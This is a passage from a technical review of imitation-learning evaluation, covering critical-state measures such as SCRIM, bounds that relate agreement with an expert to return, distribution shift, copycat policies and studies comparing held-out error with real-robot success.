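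Uncertainty about what to do is also distinct from criticality. According to Torrey and Taylor, the best-minus-worst formula was first used to measure a learner's confidence from its own partly trained Q-values. A beginner's Q-values may be nearly equal only because it hasn't yet learned what matters, so Torrey and Taylor used the trained teacher's instead. Huang and colleagues also suggest treating a state as critical when the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions. This works only if training has encouraged the policy to act randomly wherever the choice of action matters little. Otherwise the policy may act deterministically in every state, which would make every state look critical.

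Both approaches share the policy's blind spots. If a driving policy hasn't learned that red lights matter, its own Q-values won't mark a red light as critical. An evaluator who tests the policy only in the states it rates as critical will miss the fault.

Outcomes can also vary for reasons unrelated to the current action. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, studied language models that complete tasks by calling software tools. In one test, a necessary tool is missing at first and becomes available a turn later. In one group of runs, the model always responded to the missing tool with a clean refusal, yet some runs earned the full reward and others earned nothing. The difference came from later steps. Chen and colleagues separate the two sources of variation with a standard identity,

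Var(z | s) = Var_a( Q(s, a) ) + E_a[ Var(z | s, a) ],

where z is the reward. The first term comes from the choice of action and the second from everything that follows. They estimated both by sampling several actions in the same state and then replaying the rest of the task several times after each.

With the Gemma model, the action term was larger for the reply after the tool appeared (0.027) than for the reply before (0.010). Training the later reply raised accuracy from 14% to 28%, while training the earlier one lowered it to 9.5%, though the drop comes from a single training run. The action term uses only actions that the model tends to try. If a policy always makes the same fatal mistake in some state, the term is zero, so it is more useful for finding trainable states than for testing safety.

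In a hopeless state, every action has a Q-value near zero. The policy's choice no longer matters, so all four definitions class the state as non-critical. Huang and colleagues' simulated car could steer but not brake, and it drove faster than the surrounding traffic, so it often reached states where a crash was inevitable. An evaluator looking for danger will find such states just before each crash, but the critical state came earlier, when some action could still have prevented the crash.

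### Equally good actions and slow drift

A measure that treats a state as critical only when one action is clearly best will miss the parked van. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, describe a version of HIGHLIGHTS that subtracts the second-best Q-value, rather than the worst, from the best. For the van, the difference is zero because left and right are equally safe, even though driving straight on will probably cause a crash.

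Measuring agreement only in critical states would still penalise a policy for passing a van on the left when the expert passes on the right. Amitai and Amir therefore run both policies for several steps from the point where the policies disagree, then compare the values of the states they reach. Two driving policies might each rate the other's choice of side as poor, yet end up in the same place soon afterwards. The comparison still relies on the policies' own value estimates, which may both be wrong.

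Some losses involve no critical state. Suppose that each hour's delay in treating an infection lowers a patient's chance of survival by one percentage point. A policy that waits 40 hours lowers that chance by 40 points, although no single decision to wait lowers it by more than one. The sum in the performance difference lemma still includes the full loss, but a search for critical states would find none.

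Grushin and colleagues measure the effect of several consecutive errors. Their criticality score is the expected drop in reward, from step t onwards, when random actions replace the policy's for n steps:

c(t, n) = E[reward under π] − E[reward under π with n random actions].

A quicker estimate then predicts how many random actions a policy can tolerate before the loss exceeds a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of one policy's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the lowest tolerance. Random actions are a poor model of drift, though, because random steering errors partly cancel out, while a policy that has learned to steer slightly left will keep going left.

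### Who acts afterwards

Q-values depend on who acts afterwards, and changing this can reverse the verdict on a state. Take Ross and Bagnell's junction again, where the learner always falls off the short road between the cliffs. The returns from there are:

| Choice at the junction | If the expert drives afterwards | If the learner drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Short road | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Long road | 0.9 | 0.9 |

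If the expert takes over after the junction, the short road is slightly better and the choice hardly matters. The junction is critical when the learner stays in control, because the learner can't complete the short road that the expert would choose, which makes the long road far better.

Using the learner's Q-values can also cause a critical state to be missed. When a car approaches a stopped lorry, the expert's Q-values are 0.99 for braking and 0.10 for holding speed. If the learner would accelerate on the next step and hit the lorry either way, its Q-values are 0 for both actions, and the state no longer counts as critical. Grushin and colleagues let the policy itself continue, and they acknowledge that a bad policy can make a critical situation score low. They considered letting an optimal policy take over instead but rejected this as impractical, because finding one can be intractable.

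Using the expert's continuation gives the same list of critical states for every policy, which helps when comparing several. It also fits the usual idea of recoverability, which is whether the expert could still put things right. With the learner's continuation, each policy needs its own list, but that list will include places like the junction, where following the expert gets a weaker driver into trouble. Each choice matches one of the two forms of the performance difference lemma.

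### SCRIM on simulated and real robots

In practice, SCRIM uses a third continuation, in which the learner carries on while an adversary keeps disturbing it. Ciftci and colleagues hold a cloned policy fixed and train the adversary, a separate network that adds a small disturbance to each of the policy's actions. Its reward is −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 otherwise, so it learns to cause failures. Another network, the critic, learns to predict this reward from the state and the disturbed action. To score a recorded state, the team compares the critic's predictions for the expert's action with and without the adversary's disturbance. A large difference means a small error could turn a likely success into a likely failure.

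The size limit b must be large enough for some disturbances to matter, but small enough that not every state looks critical. The team chose 0.005 after testing random noise in simulated cube stacking, where actions range from −1 to 1. Noise of up to 0.005 cut the success rate from 72% to 24%, and noise of up to 0.02 cut it to zero.

They also prove a bound that motivates using the scores in training:

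J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ K · E_{d_E}[ C_b(s) · |π(s) − a_E|² ] + smaller terms,

where K depends on b and on how heavily the task discounts later rewards. The bound uses ordinary squared error on the expert's states, weighted by criticality. It assumes that the learner's Q-values vary smoothly with the action, which may fail when a robot either grips an object or drops it. It also assumes that the expert's action is the best nearby action for the learner, which rules out cases like the junction. Ciftci and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their design and not as a guarantee, since the trained networks only approximate the quantities in it.

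The four simulated tasks were stacking a cube, turning a tap, inserting a peg and hammering a nail. In a hammering demonstration, the score peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, before it had touched anything. A small misalignment at this point leads to a poor grip and a dropped hammer. The best Q-value minus the average and the variance of the Q-values both peaked during contact instead.

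The team then retrained the policies with more weight on critical states. They compared SCRIM with equal weighting, the two older Q-value measures, and simple rules that favour states near the object or states where the expert's movements are small. They didn't test best minus worst. The table gives success rates over 100 runs per task. For the last column, they used each measure to select a quarter of the recorded states and trained on that quarter with equal weights.

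| Measure | Cube | Tap | Peg | Hammer | Average | Average with a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% | 47.0% |
| Near the object | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Small movements | 41% | 21% | 5% | 69% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Variance of Q-values | 77% | 45% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% | 47.8% |
| Best minus average | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% | 48.5% |
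| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% | 54.0% |

With 100 runs per task, a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be chance. SCRIM's gains over equal weighting are therefore convincing for the cube and the hammer but not for the tap. The cube and tap figures also come from the best of several values of b. With the other values, success ranged from 73% to 83% for the cube, still above equal weighting, and from 37% to 42% for the tap, about the same as equal weighting. The peg result fits the earlier finding that the peg policy was already accurate in critical states, which left little for the weighting to improve.

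SCRIM's selected quarter of the data gave a higher average success rate than the full data with equal weights (54.0% against 48.5%), but success on the peg task fell from 26% to 13%.

On a real robot arm, the team used π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Training the adversary took 50 episodes for stacking a cube and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Reweighting raised success from 56% to 76% on the cube and from 56% to 88% on the tape. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, so the gain on the cube is five extra successes, which could be luck, and the gain on the tape is eight, which is less likely to be. Training on a quarter of the data selected by SCRIM gave success rates of 68% on the cube and 60% on the tape, compared with 52% and 48% for a random quarter.

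The team also trained a network to correct the policy's actions instead of disrupting them, using the same number of robot episodes. It reached 60% on the cube and only 4% on the tape. Ciftci and colleagues argue that an adversary has an easier search because far more actions break a task than improve it. This advantage varies by task, and in simulated hammering, with equal amounts of practice, the correcting network reached 79% and SCRIM 74%.

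To test whether high scores mark vulnerable moments, the team let the adversary act only in high-scoring states. In simulated hammering, disturbing the top-scoring 10% of steps lowered success by 20 points, while disturbing a random 10% lowered it by 1. For the cube, disturbing the top-scoring 5% of steps lowered success by 13 points, compared with 6 for a random 5%. The test isn't fully independent, because the same adversary helped produce the scores. Random noise of the same size in high-scoring states lowered success by at most 3 points on any task. A high score therefore indicates vulnerability to errors in a particular direction, which matters for a given policy only if that policy makes errors in that direction.

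SCRIM loses one of the main advantages of agreement metrics because the policy has to act, and fail, many times. The simulated adversaries each needed between 100,000 and a million steps. Half-trained ones were much less reliable, and on three of the four tasks their scores identified vulnerable moments no better than chance. Where real failures would be serious, these trials could be run in simulation. Ciftci and colleagues tried this by recreating the real cube-stacking task in a simulator. The simulated scores correlated with those from the robot, and weighting by them raised success in the simulator from 40% to 66%. They have not yet tested whether the improvement carries over to the real robot.

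## When agreement is a valid proxy for return

Measuring how much each disagreement with the expert reduces return usually means letting the policy act and sometimes fail, so evaluators would like to know when they can rely on agreement alone. That depends on what they want to conclude, because showing that a policy is nearly as good as the expert requires different assumptions from showing that it is better than another policy.

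### The premises

The argument for using agreement is that a policy that rarely disagrees with the expert will do about as well as the expert, and that a policy that disagrees less will do better. Each of the argument's several premises supports a different part of this conclusion.

| Premise | What it allows an evaluator to conclude |
|---|---|
| The agreement score comes from states the policy will meet | The mismatch rate gives the number of disagreements per episode |
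| No disagreement costs much | Few disagreements mean a small return gap |
| All disagreements cost about the same | Fewer disagreements mean a higher return |
| The expert is good | A return close to the expert's is a high return |
| The expert's action is the only good one | Every mismatch is a mistake |
| The sample contains the states that matter | The measured rate covers critical states too |

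An evaluator rarely needs all of these conditions. Equal costs matter for ranking policies, but not for showing that one policy's return is close to the expert's. If a policy agrees with the expert throughout almost every episode, the only assumption the evaluator needs about costs is a limit on how much return one episode can lose.

### The simplest guarantee

Suppose the total reward in an episode always lies between 0 and R, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let p be the share of the expert's episodes in which the policy would disagree at least once, and let ε be its mismatch rate per step on the expert's states. Then

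J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ R × p ≤ R × H × ε.

To prove this, we can run the expert and the policy side by side with the same randomness, so that they start in the same state and the same action always has the same result. The two episodes are identical until the policy first disagrees, so if it never disagrees, both collect the same reward. Otherwise the expert collects at most R and the policy at least 0, so the difference is at most R. The policy disagrees at least once in a share p of episodes, so the average difference is at most R × p. The chance p of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is H × ε.

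The guarantee needs agreement only on the expert's states, because a policy can't leave those states without first disagreeing in one of them. But the guarantee is weak over long episodes. If a policy disagrees with the expert on 0.1% of steps and an episode has 1,000 steps, the limit on the gap in return is R × 1,000 × 0.001 = R. No policy can have a gap larger than R, so a 99.9% match rate guarantees nothing about return, and the policy might make one fatal mistake in every episode.

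The same mismatch rate is compatible with very different values of p. If the policy makes one mistake in every episode, p is 100%. If it gets all 1,000 steps wrong in one episode out of 1,000 and makes no other mistakes, p is 0.1% and the gap is at most 0.001R. If mistakes are independent, p is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An evaluator can calculate p from the same recordings as the match rate, and p always gives at least as tight a guarantee.

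If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the limit becomes H²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* presents this as the classic result for behaviour cloning and notes that losses do grow with the square of the horizon in some tasks. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step and earns nothing from its first mistake onward. A first mistake at step t has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses the rewards for the remaining H − t + 1 steps. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the expected loss is about 368 out of 1,000. When mistakes are rare enough that most episodes have none, the loss is about εH²/2, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss.

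### Recoverable mistakes

Most mistakes don't ruin the rest of an episode. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* gives a better guarantee for tasks in which the expert could always put things right. If no action has a disagreement cost above u in any state the policy visits, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ u × H × ε_π,

where ε_π is the mismatch rate on the policy's own states. This follows directly from the performance difference lemma, since the policy disagrees H × ε_π times per episode on average and loses at most u each time.

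With an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, the policy disagrees with the expert once per episode on average, so the gap is at most u. If the expert could correct any swerve with a delay of one second, the policy would lose at most one second per trip on average. But a single unrecoverable state can raise u to the value of the whole episode, which makes the guarantee as weak as before.

The evaluator also has to measure the mismatch rate, ε_π, in states the policy itself reaches. After its first disagreement, a policy may reach states where nobody has measured its agreement, and it may then make a minor mistake at every remaining step, like the policy that kept delaying treatment for an infection. Measuring ε_π this way means letting the policy act and asking the expert what they would have done, which is less convenient than using recordings.

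### Log loss over whole episodes

Foster and colleagues give the strongest theoretical reason to trust behaviour cloning in long tasks. They study policies trained to minimise log loss and prove that the number of recordings needed does not have to grow with the horizon. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the guarantee is

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of recorded expert episodes and |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 episodes bring the gap below 1% of R, whether each episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

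The horizon drops out because the sum of −ln π(a | s) over an episode is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy takes the expert's action at every step. Minimising log loss therefore makes whole recorded episodes as probable as possible. Foster and colleagues show that this limits how much the distribution of the policy's episodes differs from the expert's, measured by squared Hellinger distance, and that the return gap is at most 4R times that distance.

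Their proof also uses the fact that at least one disagreement is equally likely in the expert's episodes and in the policy's own, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's states, which supply the data, to the policy's states, which determine its return, therefore adds no factor of H.

This does not rule out a large gap for the policy with a small error at every step. If L is the average total log loss over an episode, the policy agrees with a deterministic expert throughout an episode with probability at least e^(−L), so the gap is at most R(1 − e^(−L)). A loss of 0.001 per step gives L = 1 over 1,000 steps, so the gap could be as large as 63% of R. Foster and colleagues' guarantee avoids the problem by limiting the error over a whole episode, so the error per step must be smaller when episodes are longer.

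The guarantee has several assumptions:

- The candidate policies include an exact copy of the expert.
- The largest possible total reward, R, does not grow with the horizon. If each step can earn up to 1, the gap can grow in proportion to H, which is still better than H².
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. If it has a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies grows so quickly with H that the extra factor returns.
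- The recordings are complete, independent episodes, and training finds the policy with the lowest log loss.

The assumption about shared parameters explains an apparent conflict with a result by Rajaraman and colleagues. They prove that for every learning method there is a task with S states where a gap of order SH²/N remains after N expert episodes, even if the learner can act and ask the expert for advice. In their setting, the right action in a state can change from step to step, so the learner has far more to learn.

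Foster and colleagues tested their theory with imitators that had the same network design as the expert, so a perfect copy was possible. They also rescaled rewards to keep the expert's total reward constant. The gap between the expert's return and the imitator's did not grow with episode length in a walking simulation or the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a task that required closing a series of brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy.

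The formula is more useful for explaining how errors scale than for certifying a particular network. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. If each setting counts as a candidate policy, the formula requires about nine billion episodes for a gap of 1% of R. Other versions of the theorem measure complexity less crudely, but an evaluator would still have to know that the other assumptions hold.

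### When the policy cannot copy the expert

Often no candidate policy matches the expert exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. At a junction, a human driver may understand a hand gesture that the car's software can't recognise. A person fitting a peg into a hole can feel the contact, while many robots have no sense of touch. Even two robots of the same model differ slightly because of manufacturing faults and wear.

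Log loss then loses much of its advantage. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases in which the best candidate's distribution over episodes is within squared Hellinger distance ε² of the expert's, yet log-loss training selects a policy whose distance is of order ε²H. They prove that every training objective that sums a separate score for each step can have this problem, even if the learner can query the expert. Another method avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical.

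A policy that can't copy the expert everywhere will make some mistakes, and it should make the ones that reduce return least. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner has to interact with the environment to find out which mistakes these are. Viano and colleagues proved a related result in July 2026. They consider two-step tasks in which the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which gives the expert's Q-values. Even then, any method that uses only expert recordings may need a number of episodes proportional to the number of states. OVI, which can query the expert, needs a number of queries that doesn't depend on the number of states.

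Interaction is less valuable when the learner can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method improves on log-loss training in every case in this setting, although interaction can help in particular cases. Viano and colleagues' experiments on four simulated control tasks fit this pattern. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well when the learner's network had 64 neurons per layer, like the expert's, but got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI still did well with two neurons per layer.

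### Continuous actions

Guarantees based on exact agreement are of little use for steering angles or motor forces, because a policy almost never reproduces a continuous action exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of learning a curve from n exact samples. The learner's typical error can shrink to about 1/n, but its expected mismatch rate can still be 100%, because its predictions are slightly wrong almost everywhere. An evaluator therefore has to measure the size of the error, but even a small error at each recorded state may grow when the policy acts.

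One of their examples involves a single number x that the policy should keep at zero. At each step,

x_(t+1) = ξρx_t + u_t,

where u_t is the action, ρ is a known number above 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert knows ξ and could cancel any displacement immediately by choosing u = −ξρx. It never has to do so, because its very first action is exactly right and x stays at zero. The recordings therefore contain no information about ξ.

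Suppose the learner's first action is slightly wrong and the learner responds to displacements with u = kx. Each step multiplies the displacement by k + ρ or k − ρ, depending on ξ. For any k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of at least ρ. With ρ = 1.05, an initial error of 0.001 can grow to 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

Displacements in this example would grow even if nobody acted. The main theorem covers systems that seem much safer, where displacements die out both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. It assumes that the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic, and that the learner's is smooth and either deterministic or equally noisy in every state. In the worst case, the learner's loss when it acts for H steps is still about 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling and some constants. That factor is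 about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. No method that learns only from recordings can avoid it with such a policy. If displacements can grow on their own, the factor can reach 2^H, and no type of policy avoids it.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of the safer kind. As a cloned policy trained, its error on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse when it controlled the system. Even random actions did better than the learned policies, because the system settled by itself.

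These are worst cases, and the same team found conditions that avoid them. If the demonstrations vary enough around the expert's usual path, the learner can see how the expert responds to displacements, and behaviour cloning no longer suffers exponential growth in error. Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems, long enough chunks limit the build-up of errors regardless of the horizon. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that policies that make a new decision at every step, using older states, do about as well as policies that use chunking, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from making fewer decisions.

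Dividing continuous actions into a finite number of bins makes exact agreement possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the rounding error then grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state. An evaluator would have to check both conditions separately. Low action error can't establish that errors will stay small, since the recordings in the example above are the same for either value of ξ.

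### From guarantees to rankings

A limit on each policy's return gap doesn't show which gap is larger. In the earlier example with 100-step episodes, policy A is wrong only at critical steps, which occur in 2% of episodes, while policy B makes only harmless mistakes. When failure pays 0, the guarantee gives these limits:

| Policy | Episodes with a disagreement | Largest possible gap | True gap |
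|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | nearly 100% | about 1 | 0 |

Both limits are correct, but choosing the policy with the lower limit selects the worse one.

If no candidate beats the expert, the limit caps the regret from choosing a policy at R × p. For A, the cap is 0.02, which may be acceptable. If failure has a return of −1,000, the range of returns R is 1,001 and the cap rises to 20.02, which would probably be unacceptable when a successful episode has a return of only 1.

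Match rate ranks policies correctly if every disagreement lowers return by the same amount and the evaluator measures each policy's match rate on the states that policy visits. If the amounts vary between c_min and c_max, a policy is still certain to have the lower return if it disagrees more than c_max/c_min times as often as another. For example, if the most harmful disagreement lowers return five times as much as the least harmful, disagreeing six times as often is enough. But if some disagreements don't lower return at all, c_min is zero and no ratio is large enough to guarantee the ranking.

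Suppose policy A makes only some of policy B's mistakes and otherwise follows the expert. A is then better than B if the decisions are separate, such as reading unrelated X-rays, and the expert's choice is always the best one. But A can be worse than B when one decision leads to another. At the junction between the short road along the cliffs and the longer, safe road, the expert takes the short road. B takes the long road and earns 0.9. B would drive off the cliff on the short road, but it never goes that way. If A copies the expert at the junction but has B's other faults, it makes fewer mistakes than B, yet it drives off the cliff and earns nothing.

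A's return is at least as high as B's if, wherever the two policies differ, A's action is at least as good as B's when B takes over afterwards. This follows from the performance difference lemma, with B in the expert's place. The condition fails at the junction because B can't drive the short road.

### Imperfect experts and several good actions

All these guarantees compare the policy with the expert, so any gap between the expert and the best possible policy must be added. If the expert succeeds 80% of the time and the best possible policy 95%, a policy within 2 points of the expert might still be 17 points below the best.

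The side-by-side argument also applies to improvements over the expert. A policy that behaves identically to the expert throughout 99% of episodes can raise the success rate by at most one percentage point.

At lower levels of agreement, a policy can do better or worse than the expert. Suppose the expert succeeds 80% of the time and two policies each depart from its behaviour in 10% of episodes. One departs only when the expert would have failed and succeeds each time, so its success rate is 90%. The other departs only when the expert would have succeeded and fails each time, so its success rate is 70%. The two policies can still have the same match rate. A better expert leaves less room for improvement. If the expert succeeded 99% of the time, a policy could improve on it in at most one episode in a hundred.

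A different problem arises when the expert has several good actions to choose from. For example, a driver might pass ten parked vans on each trip and be equally likely to pass each van on either side. A policy that copies these odds perfectly will match all ten choices on only one trip in 1,024, on average. About 99.9% of trips will therefore include a disagreement, even though the return gap is zero.

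Foster and colleagues handle variable experts by comparing the probabilities of whole episodes. In general, the gap shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. The slower rate comes from differences in Q-value among the expert's choices. If the driver varies only between equally good sides, those differences are zero and the gap shrinks as 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the driver is sometimes careful and sometimes reckless, the policy has to learn how often the driver is each, which takes more data.

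When the expert is optimal, every action it takes in a state is a best action there. Viano and colleagues show that a learner can therefore treat all those actions as equally good. An evaluator could do the same and accept any action the expert sometimes takes in that state. However, it would reject some good actions if the sample of expert behavior were small, and accept some bad ones if the expert were fallible.

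### Low stakes

In some settings, average behaviour is all that matters. *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes one such setting in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. A situation is low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much and developers can collect new data and retrain the system before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible.

In the formal definition, ρ is the most that a single decision can change total utility, if an aligned system makes every later decision. This is the same idea as recoverability, with the aligned system in place of the expert. The delay k is the number of decisions that pass before training can take account of a given one. Christiano aims for a total loss, relative to an aligned system, of order ρk√T over T decisions. The average loss per decision is of order ρk/√T, which falls as T grows. With ρ = 1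 and k = 100, and ignoring constants, the average loss is about 1 after 10,000 decisions and 0.1 after a million.

Retraining makes it less important for the original data to cover every state. A system may do badly when it meets an unfamiliar state, but it then learns from the new data and does little harm in the meantime. Christiano's argument relies on a theorem about convex losses, a class of relatively simple training problems. Neural networks fall outside this class, but he expects a similar result for them, though he doesn't prove one.

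The argument also assumes that training uses a good measure of each decision's utility. Agreement with a fallible expert may not be a good measure, and retraining the policy to agree with that expert would preserve the expert's mistakes. Small losses can also accumulate, and Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate through a long series of small changes that people don't understand.

Low stakes are plausible for a music service, where a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes and the developers can soon retrain the system. That assumption fails for a car that might run a red light, because a crash could kill someone before the car is retrained. The developers need to find that fault before deployment, but recordings of a driver who always stops at red lights don't show what happens when a car fails to stop.

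## Failures that expert demonstrations cannot show

Recordings of an expert can leave out critical states for two reasons. First, the expert may never enter a state. A careful driver never has two wheels on the verge at speed, so the recordings don't show how to get back onto the road. Second, the expert may leave a state at once. Drivers pull away within a second or so of a light turning green, so the recordings contain almost no frames of a car still standing there ten seconds later. Either way, an agreement score computed on the recordings stays the same however badly a policy would act in the missing states.

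### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

A policy in control starts in the same states as the expert, but eventually it makes a small error, such as steering half a degree too far left, and reaches a state slightly unlike any in the recordings. It has less training data for such states, so its next error tends to be larger and takes it somewhere even less familiar. The resulting gap between the expert's state distribution and the policy's is called distribution shift. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a vehicle that couldn't reliably avoid obstacles even where the team had collected the training data. Difficult situations were rare in that data, and the policy hadn't learned to recover from its errors.

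An expert who never drifts can't demonstrate how to correct a drift, so some teams disturb the expert on purpose. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) added noise to their simulated expert driver's controls so that the recordings would cover more states.

How far a recorded score can mislead depends on how much more often the policy visits a state than the expert does. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, use the largest such ratio,

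C = max over s of d_π(s) / d_E(s).

If the policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the expert's states, it disagrees on at most C × ε of its own, where C is the highest ratio, across states, of the policy's time there to the expert's. Suppose the car spends 5% of its time near the verge when the policy drives and 0.5% when the expert does, and no other state has a higher ratio. C is then 10, so a policy that disagrees with the expert on 1% of the recorded states could disagree on up to 10% of the states it meets when driving. If the expert never goes near the verge but the policy does, C is infinite, and the recorded rate puts no limit on how often the policy errs there.

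Distribution shift does little harm when a policy can copy the expert almost perfectly. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the simulated tasks common in imitation research. They concluded that those tasks are too easy for errors to build up as they do in real robots, so a good result on them is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

### Policies that repeat the previous action

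Some policies learn to predict the expert's next action from the previous one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording has 100 steps, and the driver brakes for the first 50 and accelerates once the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only at step 51, so its match rate is 99%. But when the policy drives, it repeats its own last action, so once it brakes at the red light, it keeps braking after the light turns green.

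A policy can copy its previous action without receiving that action as an input, because two consecutive observations are often enough to infer it. Wen and colleagues looked for this habit in six simulated robot tasks, using cloned policies that had access to the last two observations. They trained a separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions. In every task, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the squared prediction error for the clone was about one-eighth of that for the expert. The clones that were most predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn the least reward, although six tasks are too few to establish a firm relationship. In a task with a running robot, some clones never started moving from rest.

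Giving a policy more information can therefore improve its agreement with the expert while lowering its return. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking well but is useless on the road, because the light stays off until the car brakes. To test this, they displayed the previous action as a small number on the screen in several Atari games. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower held-out loss than one that saw the ordinary screen, but earned less reward.

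de Haan and colleagues also reprint results from earlier work on a simulated car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A version with access to its own past positions had a lower held-out loss than a version without (0.834 against 0.989), but needed about twice as many interventions and had about twice as many collisions. The number of collisions varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

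Researchers disagree about why this happens. De Haan and colleagues say that the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that these experiments contain no hidden common cause, since the policy can observe every relevant variable. They argue that cloning would find the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every state and a policy flexible enough to represent the expert. On their account, the policy relies on features that predict the expert's actions well in the recordings but change their meaning once the policy's own actions influence them. The two explanations suggest different remedies in training, but under either one, someone who chose a policy's inputs by held-out loss would have chosen the worse player of Pong.

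Codevilla and colleagues found a closely related failure, which they call the inertia problem, in a driving simulator. A recorded car that is stationary in one frame is nearly always stationary in the next, so a policy can learn that low speed means no throttle. After stopping at a light, or for no good reason, it then has difficulty starting again. The team counted the trips that failed because the car had stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. More hours of similar driving added many more examples of cars staying still, but relatively few of the moments that matter. Also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image made it more successful, but some cars still got stuck.

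### Cowling's robot arm

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of held-out error with success on a real robot. The task was to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket, using a low-cost arm called the SO-101. A person recorded 225 demonstrations by operating the arm remotely, and Cowling set aside 25 of them to score the policies. Each policy learned from 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the remaining demonstrations.

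Cowling tested four families of policy. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from models already trained on other data. Cowling also trained a second version of Diffusion Policy on demonstrations with the idle opening seconds removed, making five model lines. The study covers 82 checkpoints (saved copies of a trained policy) and 930 trials on the robot. Cowling measured agreement with the expert by the mean absolute action error across the arm's joints.

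In every model line, more demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate, so the two had to be correlated. To test whether the error predicted success beyond this shared effect, Cowling simulated results in which checkpoints from the same model line had the same chance of success if they were trained on the same number of demonstrations. The table compares the real correlations with the simulated ones. A useful error metric would have a rank correlation close to −1 with success.

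| Model line | Error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with equally many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle time removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

For ACT, error has a correlation of −0.88 with success, but the number of demonstrations predicts success just as well. None of the correlations in the last column is distinguishable from chance. Error may still be informative among similar checkpoints, since most checkpoints had only ten trials. This gives their success rates a standard error of around 15 percentage points, which could hide a modest relationship.

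Among the five model lines trained on 200 demonstrations, those with the lowest errors tended to succeed least often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of its 110 trials across all amounts of training data.

There are two reasons to be careful with the +0.90 correlation. It comes from only five items, two of which are versions of the same method, although only 5 of the 120 possible orderings would give a correlation that high. The errors also cover different lengths of time. Each policy predicts a series of actions before taking a new observation, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps, SmolVLA and π0.5 over 50, and Diffusion Policy over 24. Predictions get worse further into the future, so the comparison favored Diffusion Policy and put ACT at a disadvantage.

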